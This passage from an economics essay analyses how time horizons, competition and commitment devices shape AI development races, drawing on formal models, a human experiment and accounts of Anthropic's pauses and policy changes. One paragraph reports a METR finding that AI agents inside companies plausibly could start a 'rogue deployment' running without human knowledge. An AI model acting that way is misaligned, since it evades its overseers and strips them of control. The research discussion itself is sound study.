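Officials below the autocrat can have short horizons as well. In China, Li and Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion if their provinces' economies grew quickly while they were in charge. An official judged this way has a reason to avoid precautions that slow growth now and bring benefits under a successor.

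Overall, the evidence doesn't show that autocracies generally plan further ahead than democracies. A secure autocrat can stick with a policy, good or bad, for longer than most elected leaders can.

### How governments bind their successors

Democratic governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits that arrive decades later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied when they do this by examining pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He found that politicians needed to feel fairly safe at the next election, to believe that the later benefits would arrive, and to have enough power to overcome the organised groups that would pay.

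The second condition depends on what later governments will do. In 1935 the US Congress scheduled a series of payroll tax increases, partly to build up a reserve for future pensions. The rate for workers was supposed to rise from 1% to 3% by 1949, but Congress repeatedly postponed the increases, and the rate was still 1% that year.

Canada's 1997 pension reform lasted better. It raised contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, and a separate body invested the money. The federal government can't change the plan's main terms without the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces, containing two-thirds of the population. This gave workers some assurance that their extra contributions would still be there when they retired.

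Ordinary statutes offer weaker protection. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set emissions limits years in advance and then meet them. It also created an independent committee to report on progress. A government that misses a target risks embarrassment and a court case. But a simple majority in Parliament can repeal the law, and in October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to do so if it won power.

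Governments can also hand a decision to an independent agency. Central banks are the usual example, since politicians may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve terms of up to fourteen years, longer than any president can normally serve. In the example of the untested AI system, a regulator required by law to order a shutdown might be harder to dissuade than a minister. The regulator would still need political support, because the legislature could change the law once the drawbacks of a shutdown became clear.

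Treaties make a commitment harder to abandon because doing so breaks a promise to other countries, though many allow a party to leave. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 and left it in June 2002 after giving six months' notice.

Making a commitment hard to reverse also makes its mistakes hard to fix. This is a bigger problem for AI than for pensions, because officials can forecast the number of old people fairly well, while a limit based on today's AI training methods may soon be useless. One solution is to make the duty permanent and let an agency revise the technical details, but a government could then weaken the rule by weakening the agency.

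### When the danger is extinction

The *Green Book*'s 1% allowance for catastrophe should grow if the danger grows. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines an awkward consequence of this in a simple model.

Suppose humanity faces a chance M of extinction each year, and each person also faces a chance m of dying from ordinary causes. Someone who cares only about themselves gives next year's well-being a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m). A planner who cares about everyone, in a population where births replace deaths, gives it a weight of 1 − M. The planner leaves out m because other people will be there to benefit after ordinary deaths, but includes M because extinction would leave nobody to benefit.

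If M is 1% a year, the planner values a benefit twenty years away at 82% of its full worth, but if M is 10%, at only 12%. A society that accepts it is in greater danger therefore has less reason to invest in the distant future, including projects that would make it safer. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe a measure will reduce the risk, which resembles Jacobs's second condition.

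When the annual risk to survival is higher, reducing it slightly is worth less, but eliminating it is worth more. Suppose each year of survival is worth 1 and the planner discounts at 3% for reasons other than this risk, M. The future is then worth 1/(0.03 + M), or about 7.7 when M is 10%. Cutting M to 9% adds only about 0.6, because the remaining risk still threatens everything gained. Eliminating it adds about 26, compared with about 8 if M had started at 1%.

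In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider how much extinction risk a planner who weighs everyone's welfare should accept in return for faster growth. They compare two futures. In one, people stay in control of AI and consumption grows at 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the economy and growth rises to 30%, but there is some chance that everyone dies immediately. The planner accepts the second future only if that chance is low enough.

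The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly the well-being added by extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. At a value of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. Above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much consumption rises.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk at a 5% discount rate | At 3% | At 0.2% |
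|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 45% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.0013% | 0.0012% | 0.0002% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, which they consider more realistic, and a discount rate of 3%. Their planner then refuses any immediate risk above 0.28%. With a value of 1, the planner accepts a 45% chance of killing everyone.

Greater patience can lead a planner to accept either more or less immediate risk. The paper says that a more patient planner accepts more, but its own figures show this only when risk aversion is low. In that case well-being keeps rising with wealth, so a patient planner expects an enormous gain from centuries of fast growth. If well-being instead has a ceiling, people will eventually get close to it even with growth of 1.75% a year, so a patient planner can wait and has little reason to risk everything to get there sooner.

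If extinction is certain but comes later, a more patient planner is always more cautious. With risk aversion at 1.5, a planner who discounts at 5% accepts the fast-growing future only if it lasts at least 118 years. The minimum rises to 196 years at a 3% discount rate and to more than 3,500 years at 0.2%.

The figure of 45% also depends on the planner having only two choices, to gamble now or never. If delay could make the technology safe, then on the paper's assumptions a planner with risk aversion of 1 and a discount rate of 3% would wait about eight years to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. So even a planner willing to take large risks for growth would accept a long delay if it worked.

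These results are more useful for identifying what the answer depends on than for setting a policy limit. Nobody knows how risk-averse humanity is about its own extinction, and the main calculations leave out the lives AI might save through better medicine. Counting those lives would make the gamble more attractive. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the actual decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to take this risk.

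The planner in this model has no rivals, but a real government may believe that the first country to build such a system will dominate the others for generations. The further ahead such a government plans, the more it may want to build the system first.

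## When impatient rivals race and when they hold back

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every round is the same game, but in an AI race both the danger and the profits change as the systems improve. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh model such a race between two firms that care only about profit, and ask when the firms would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

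### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two units of time gains two units of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the highest capability that researchers and institutions can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

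There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rises or stays the same as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the system it has already built stays dangerous until safety catches up. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

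A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits of e^(αA − βB) at each moment. Its own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so two firms that advance together both get richer. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β because two racing firms could otherwise expect infinite profits.

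Racing in this model makes profits grow faster from then on, and it makes the danger grow too. Unlike cheating in the prisoner's dilemma, it brings no immediate reward.

### Why there are two cutoffs

The danger keeps changing during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make endless racing worth exactly as much to the firms as it is under the changing one. Suppose the firms start level on the threshold. As a multiple of current profits, the future is then worth

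1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard) if both race forever, and

1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever.

When both firms race, each firm's profits grow (1 − g)(α − β) faster than when both pace. If the effective hazard is smaller than this difference, racing together is worth more to each firm than pacing together. A firm that races also gets at least the value of racing together, whatever its rival does. It gets exactly that value if the rival races too, and more if the rival is slower, because it earns more while facing the same danger, which depends only on the leader. No threat from the rival can therefore deter it from racing, so permanent pacing is impossible.

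The second cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader is on the threshold and slows from full speed to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids all danger until the rival catches up. The rival's progress costs the leader the same either way, so β doesn't enter the comparison. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, even this brief safety is worth the lost growth, and racing from every position no longer makes sense.

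| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing from every position |

In the middle range, each firm wants to pace if the other will, and to race if the other always races. Both prefer pacing together, but neither can bring it about alone. The range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it widens as each firm loses more from the other's progress, and disappears if neither loses anything.

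The strategy that supports pacing is more forgiving than grim trigger. A firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, while the leader stops at a point it chooses and waits. Once they are level, both pause until safety catches up with them, then pace along the threshold. But if safety starts far behind, waiting for it means a long period of danger and lost growth, so the firms keep racing.

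### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 1/2 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and 1/2 × 2 = 1.0. They set the hazard at about 6.41 times the leader's distance above the threshold. Two racing firms move away from the threshold at a speed of 1/2, so after time t the hazard is about 3.21t, and the chance that no disaster has happened is e^(−1.60t²).

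With r = 3, the value of endless racing is the integral of e^(−2t − 1.60t²) over all future time, which is about 0.345. The effective hazard is therefore 1/0.345 − 2, or 0.90, which lies between the two cutoffs.

The unit of time can be any length, so a discount rate of 3 is not necessarily as high as it looks. If the unit is twenty years, r = 3 means 15% a year. A firm's own racing then raises its profits by 10% a year, and its rival's racing lowers them by 5%. The 0.90 is Fudenberg and Koh's figure, and the other rows of the table apply their formula to different discount rates.

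| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Worth of pacing, in years of current profits | Worth of racing together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 (10% a year) | 1.12 | 13.3 | 9.4 | Pacing |
| r = 3 (15% a year) | 0.90 | 8.0 | 6.9 | Either |
| r = 7 (35% a year) | 0.47 | 3.08 | 3.09 | Racing |

The outcome changes at discount rates of about 12.5% and 32% a year. The technology is the same in every row, and so is the hazard at each stage of the race, but impatient firms give less weight to the later and more dangerous stages. Two racing firms reach an even chance of disaster after about thirteen years. A firm that discounts at 10% a year values a dollar received then at about 27 cents, while one that discounts at 35% values it at about one cent.

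No cleverer strategy would keep the most impatient firms from racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that endless racing is the only possible outcome from a level start if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the sum of r and the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). That threshold is 5 here, and the sum is 7.47 for the firms in the last row.

At a discount rate of 15% a year, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose a firm on the threshold leads by 0.1 units of capability, or two years of development at full speed. Racing on is worth 6.90 years of its current profits. Pacing until its rival catches up is worth 6.79 if the rival then keeps racing, and 7.40 if the rival joins it in pacing. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that its rival will follow.

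A larger lead makes restraint less attractive, because the leader gives up more by letting its rival catch up. In this example, a leader more than about six years ahead does better by racing forever than by slowing at once, even if it is certain its rival would eventually catch up and then match its pace. Close rivals may therefore find it easier to slow down together than a dominant firm and a distant follower would.

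### When patience matters

The discount rate affects the outcome in this example only because the hazard grows. The effective hazard is an average of the hazards firms would face during a race, weighted by the discounted profits they expect at each date. More patient firms put more weight on later dates, when the hazard is higher. If the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold, the average is the same for every firm. In that case, a firm that discounts at 5% a year behaves like one that discounts at 50%, because neither cutoff contains r.

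This seems to conflict with the prisoner's dilemma, where impatience favours cheating because the punishment comes later. Here, racing increases profit growth and danger at the same time, and discounting reduces both equally. A rival also sees the change of speed at once and can respond before the cheat has gained anything.

Whether longer horizons would slow an AI race therefore depends partly on how the danger develops. If each new generation of AI systems is riskier than the last, patient owners have more reason to stop early. If the risk appears all at once and then stays level, more patience changes nothing in the basic model.

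Faster safety research also makes firms more likely to hold back. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the worked example, with r still at 3, the effective hazard falls from 0.90 to about 0.54. But the cutoffs fall further, to 0.25 and 0.5, so the firms move from the middle range to pacing. They give up less by holding back, because they can now advance at three-quarters of full speed without any danger. However, if the danger rises slowly enough above the threshold, firms still race even when safety research advances at almost full speed.

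Firms become more cautious only when a technology is more than mildly dangerous. They race whenever the extra growth matters more to them than the danger, and this could still leave everyone else facing a serious risk.

### Hidden models

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are used internally for months before the public sees them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a capability is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it produces neither profit nor danger.

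A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for a time L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but it can't exceed full speed, so the lead doesn't shrink while both race. A longer detection lag increases the gain from cheating and delays the rival's response.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms won't pace however short the lag is. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, they can pace however long the lag is, because even a permanent lead isn't worth the danger. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than some limit. (This result requires a hazard that levels off below the upper cutoff, so it doesn't cover the worked example, where the hazard rises without end.)

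A hypothetical market in which firms grow mostly by taking customers from each other illustrates how long the lag can be. Racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 100% a year, and a rival's racing lowers them at a rate of 95%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. Any hazard between 2.5% and 50% a year then falls in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the following limits.

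| Discount rate | Longest lag if the hazard is 5% a year | If it is 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 7 months | 19 months |
| 15% a year | 5 months | 13 months |
| 30% a year | 2 months | 7 months |

These inputs are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that a delay of several months can decide the outcome. With a six-month delay, firms that discount at 15% a year could sustain pacing if the hazard were 10% a year, but not if it were 5%.

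Patience matters here, even though the hazard is constant, because cheating is detected only after a lag. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that cheats gains while its rival is unaware and loses afterwards. If detection were immediate, firms in all six cases could sustain pacing.

Two evenly matched firms can also get stuck in a race at any lag and any level of danger, however high. If one expects the other to race, slowing down on its own would put it behind without making it safer, because its rival would still set the level of danger. The upper cutoff doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a firm that is already ahead and can reduce the danger by slowing down.

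Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal research. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so these companies are willing to let an outsider in at least sometimes. But to support pacing, an evaluator would have to notice a sudden acceleration quickly and be free to tell the firm's rivals.

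METR also concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an internal system is harmless until its developer deploys it. If internal use is already dangerous, outsiders have a reason to monitor it even when rivals would learn nothing useful from the monitoring.

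Earlier detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but never restart. If detection is slow, a firm that stops first may wait a long time for its rival to notice, so both may race until disaster strikes. Under fairly general conditions, fast enough detection guarantees that the race ends, though each firm would still prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has.

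That temptation becomes more serious if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so when trust is moderate, a small improvement in detection can destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once. A larger improvement can restore it, because a firm that stops first then knows its rival will see this and follow almost immediately. A reversible pause is easier to begin, since the first firm to slow down can speed up again if nobody joins it.

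### What the model leaves out

With two firms, each needs to watch and persuade only one rival. Cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger group because a single racing firm can keep the danger high for everyone. Gan finds in a different model that each laboratory races harder as more laboratories compete.

The firms also count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Without that concern, firms can cooperate in ways that are bad for everyone else. When the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and r plus the hazard is less than α, both firms can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns racing above the threshold, one developing while the other waits. This exposes the public to a danger that pacing would have avoided.

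In the model, safety progresses at a speed the firms can't change, but real developers employ safety researchers and decide how much computing power to give them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Competition could therefore slow the rise of the safety threshold, which would make pacing harder to sustain. But firms that agreed to slow down could put the freed resources into safety work and raise the threshold faster.

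The requirement that r exceed α − β also limits how closely the model can fit AI developers. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown at a rate far above any plausible discount rate, but no firm could keep up that growth for long. Because the model uses a fixed growth rate, it can't capture a firm that expects a few years of very fast growth followed by much slower growth.

Finally, both firms know where the safety threshold is and how quickly the danger rises above it. Real developers disagree about both. If one believes that the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, it will race whatever its rival promises. Better evidence about the danger might persuade it to hold back, but a more patient board wouldn't necessarily do so.

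## How much of the racing comes from short horizons

Greater patience leads players to hold back instead of racing in some versions of Fudenberg and Koh's model, but has no effect in others. Its effect in practice would depend on how strong a firm's impatience is relative to its other reasons to hurry. Gan compares these in a model of three AI firms that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe.

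### The takeoff period

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates during this period because better models speed up research. A firm that uses half of its computing power to make its models more capable gets through the period in 18 months and makes half of the progress in the last three months.

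Using a capable model is dangerous, and so is training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both dangers, but it takes time. A slower firm reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, though it is exposed to that stage's dangers for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure over most of the range.

If all three firms race, the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff period is 75%. If they instead follow a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Under that rule they use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research. They still finish because total computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies it by nearly 3,000 over 69 months.

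Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured either figure, so the results show only what would follow if they were right. The common rule also reflects only the firms' interests. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and its gains from having better AI sooner.

### Why each firm hurries

If all three firms waited one more month at racing speed, the total hazard over the takeoff period would fall by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3%. That would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. The firms don't wait the extra month because each gains more by hurrying.

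Suppose one firm arrives a month earlier than its rivals. At a discount rate of 3% a year, getting its payoff a month sooner is worth about 0.25% of that payoff. Its chance of winning the prize also rises from 33.3% to about 35%. In the model, each firm has a business worth 1 whoever wins, and the winner gets another 3, so a firm with a one-in-three chance expects 2. The higher chance of winning adds about 0.05, or 2.5% of that. Arriving a month early is worth about 2.75% in total of what the firm expects to receive.

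A firm that waits alone reduces only the danger from its own systems, which is a third of the total. So it will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

When all three firms follow the same rule, none gains a lead, and each firm's caution protects the other two. Discounting is then their only reason to hurry, so they accept another month of delay whenever it cuts the hazard by more than 0.25%.

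For N firms with a monthly discount rate r, the hazard reduction that a racing firm demands is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

κ measures how much a head start improves a firm's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the firms stand to gain. With three firms, Nr is 0.75%, made up of 0.25% from discounting and 0.5% from the externality. The remaining 7.5% comes from the contest.

The contest's share is large partly because Gan set κ high enough to make the firms spend half their computing power on capability research. That share therefore covers whatever discounting and the externality can't explain, which in reality could include national rivalry or founders who think the danger is much smaller than 75%.

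### Removing one cause at a time

Gan also calculates that without the contest, when arriving early no longer improves a firm's odds, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. A common rule would lower it to 6%, so removing the contest achieves 91% of the reduction that a common rule would.

The contest looks less important if the externality is removed first. If each firm counted all of the hazard from its own research, including the danger to its rivals, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33% with the contest still running. Removing the contest as well would close the remaining 39% of the gap.

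The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. If a firm counts only a third of the hazard it creates, the danger must be three times as great to outweigh any private gain from speed, including better odds of winning. Gan repeats the calculation for a less dangerous technology, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Share of the gap the contest explains if removed first | If removed second | Average |
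|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the externality explains slightly more of the gap on average than the contest does. A month of delay prevents less harm at that risk (1.7% instead of 8.3%), so a weaker incentive is enough to make the firms refuse it.

If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the externality are enough on their own to produce the race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although a race at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

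Gan's discount rate of 3% a year suits a patient firm. American chief executives in the 1990 survey reported an average hurdle rate of about 12% after inflation, though partly for reasons other than impatience. Dividing that by 12 gives 1% a month, which makes Nr 3.0%. Discounting and the externality together would then account for about 36% of the 8.3%. At the lower level of danger, 3.0% exceeds the whole 1.7%, so firms that impatient would race even if they gained nothing from being first.

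In the model, a binding rule on speed would slow the firms to the same pace without making them more patient. The White House Accord of September 2026 audits safety but leaves speed to each company, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. The firms would also slow to that pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Real firms would probably publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

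### Why firms race for something they would rather nobody built

Gan's takeoff period lasts about 28 months with two firms instead of three, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four firms, it lasts about 15 months and the chance is 81%. Adding a firm gives each of the others another rival to overtake, and each firm takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms compete, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

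Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an invented example, three equal firms compete for a prize of 90, and there is a 50% chance that the winner's system causes a disaster costing every firm 80. A firm that competes expects to gain 15 from the prize (a third of 90, halved for the chance of disaster) and lose 40 from the disaster, for a total of −25. If it drops out and the danger stays the same, it expects to lose 40. Each firm therefore competes, although all three would be better off if nobody built AGI.

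In this example, a firm is 15 better off competing than dropping out, however much weight it gives to a disaster ten years away. A longer horizon changes the decision only if the firm's own withdrawal would make the disaster less likely, which is more plausible with two competitors than with ten.

In the model, firms have a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, since such rules would spare them a race they don't want. The model is also a reason to be careful about restricting firms' resources. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few competitors they can also make it safer, because firms can spend more on both speed and safety.

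### Short races and long ones

The expected length of the race can matter even if nobody discounts the future. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that earn something from each stage of development and win a large prize at the end. A company that skips safety work moves s times as fast but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. The companies copy whichever strategies have recently earned the most, rather than planning ahead.

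In a short race the final prize is worth far more per stage than the ordinary earnings, so only the prize matters. Two safe companies share it equally. Two unsafe ones also share it, and reach it s times as fast, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off being safe if 1 is greater than s(1 − p), which means that

p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe company always beats a safe one to the prize. Allowing for this, safe behaviour tends to spread only if

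p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. In the range between 33% and 78%, all the companies would do better by being safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over, so Han and colleagues conclude that regulation should restrain it. Below 33%, restraint would only delay the benefits, and above 78% the companies choose safety anyway. The range in which companies need restraining is wider when more of them are in the race.

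In a long race the prize is too distant to matter much, and companies depend on what they earn at each stage. Safe behaviour can then spread even when companies would earn more if they all took risks. Under the model's illustrative values, with a 20% risk of a setback and a regulator that catches unsafe work half of the time, two unsafe companies would each average 1.2 per stage, against 1.0 for two safe ones, but safe behaviour still prevails. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking in such cases.

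This advice applies to setbacks that mostly hurt the companies themselves. The model measures outcomes by the companies' average earnings, and even in its version with shared setbacks, only the competitors bear the damage. Harm to the public would strengthen the case for restraint in both kinds of race.

A close prize affects the companies here much as a short horizon would, although they don't discount the future. An AI firm that talks only about the next two years may believe that the race will be over by then. Convincing its directors to think about the 2040s wouldn't change that belief.

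### People playing an AI race

These models assume how competitors will behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave people a similar choice and paid them according to the result. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

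In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and averaged nine rounds.

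The winner of a race could suffer a setback and lose everything they had gained from it. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

Two predictions the researchers made before collecting the data did not hold. They expected players facing the 90% maximum to be more careful than those facing 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to help predict their choices. The payoffs may explain part of this. If both players always choose safety in a nine-round game, each ends up with 59 units. If one player makes a single unsafe move and the other doesn't react, the player who made the unsafe move wins outright and can expect about 99 units, even at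 the 90% maximum.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players tended to follow a rival who had just chosen unsafe development. If a player had chosen safety and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development next, a rival's unsafe move raised that chance to about 65%.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safety, being one step further behind raised the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, however, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

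People in the experiment took risks in a race when impatience could hardly be the reason. The whole session took about twenty minutes, and nobody discounts £2 much over that time. But the experiment doesn't test the effect of time horizons, because every group had the same stopping rule, and it doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because everyone had a rival.

Whether companies would act the same way is uncertain. A board has more time, more information and far more to lose than someone playing for a few pounds, and it can talk to its rivals. A player's setback in the game also couldn't harm anyone else. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that people copy a rival's unsafe move, because a firm that sees its competitor cut a safety test faces much the same choice. The game can't measure how strongly a firm would react.

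### How far patience would slow the race

Gan's equations can show the effect of changing only the firms' patience. The 3% rows of the table use Gan's results. The other rows come from the same equations with different discount rates, with the strength of the contest held at Gan's value for each level of danger. Each entry gives the length of the takeoff period and the chance of catastrophe.

| | Discount rate | If the risk at full speed is 75% | If it is 25% |
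|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 12% a year | 15 months, 81% | 15 months, 29% |
| Racing | 3% a year | 18 months, 75% | 18 months, 25% |
| Racing | None | 20 months, 71% | 29 months, 13% |
| Common rule | 12% a year | 51 months, 15% | 28 months, 14% |
| Common rule | 3% a year | 69 months, 6% | 48 months, 4% |

For the more dangerous technology, making racing firms more patient helps little. Racing firms that don't discount the future at all still finish in 20 months, while impatient firms under a common rule take 51 months. For the less dangerous technology, making racing firms perfectly patient helps about as much as putting firms that discount at 12% under a common rule.

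The difference between the columns comes mostly from how strong the contest is. Gan needed a strong contest to explain why firms would race despite a 75% risk, and a much weaker one to explain it at 25%. With the stronger contest, firms facing a 25% risk would race at the model's maximum speed, however patient they were.

Patience looks more useful if firms are already impatient. Suppose the firms that spend half of their computing power on capability research discount at 12% a year, and the risk at full speed is 75%. Their impatience then explains more of the race, so the contest has to account for only about 5.3 percentage points of the 8.3%. Removing the impatience would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 27 and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 55%. That would be a large improvement but far short of what the common rule achieves.

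The model also leaves out one way patience could help. Each firm chooses a single speed and keeps to it, so it can't slow down on condition that its rivals do, or speed up again if they cheat. Firms can do both in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Longer horizons alone would therefore probably lengthen a hard-fought race by months, while a common rule could lengthen it by years. Longer horizons would have a larger effect if being first were worth less than firms now expect, or if firms could see each other's progress well enough to hold back on the condition that their rivals do too.

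## Restraint by AI firms, alone and by agreement

Frontier developers have slowed down several times without a common rule, mostly for a few weeks at a time. A longer slowdown would probably require rivals to act together, which is risky under US antitrust law even when the reason is safety.

### Promises to stop

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training its first chatbot, Claude, but decided not to release it because Amodei wanted more safety testing and hoped to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, waiting probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected it was the right decision but wasn't sure.

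In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards for them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

Anthropic has since loosened its own commitments. It had originally promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it built a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without having published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that its current policy specified which capabilities would require the fourth level. The policy still lacked the detailed tests meant to give early warning of those capabilities.

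Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

This condition makes some sense, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that slows down alone reduces the danger only if it is ahead. But if the leading companies are usually only a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant, so the new policy may rarely require it to stop.

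Anthropic's old safety pledge had the same weakness as a government's promise not to protect houses on a flood plain. It was easy to keep in 2023, when no model came close to the limits, but much harder once keeping it might have required the company to stop. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, blames the AI companies, arguing that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

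In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A post on the blog Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's offer as one it would never have to honour, because at least one rival would always refuse.

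### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, its most capable at the time, in February 2026. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until June, when Anthropic had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks and made them generally available. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

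A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales but can still use the model internally, including to help build the next one. OpenAI's pauses that summer, by contrast, interrupted its research.

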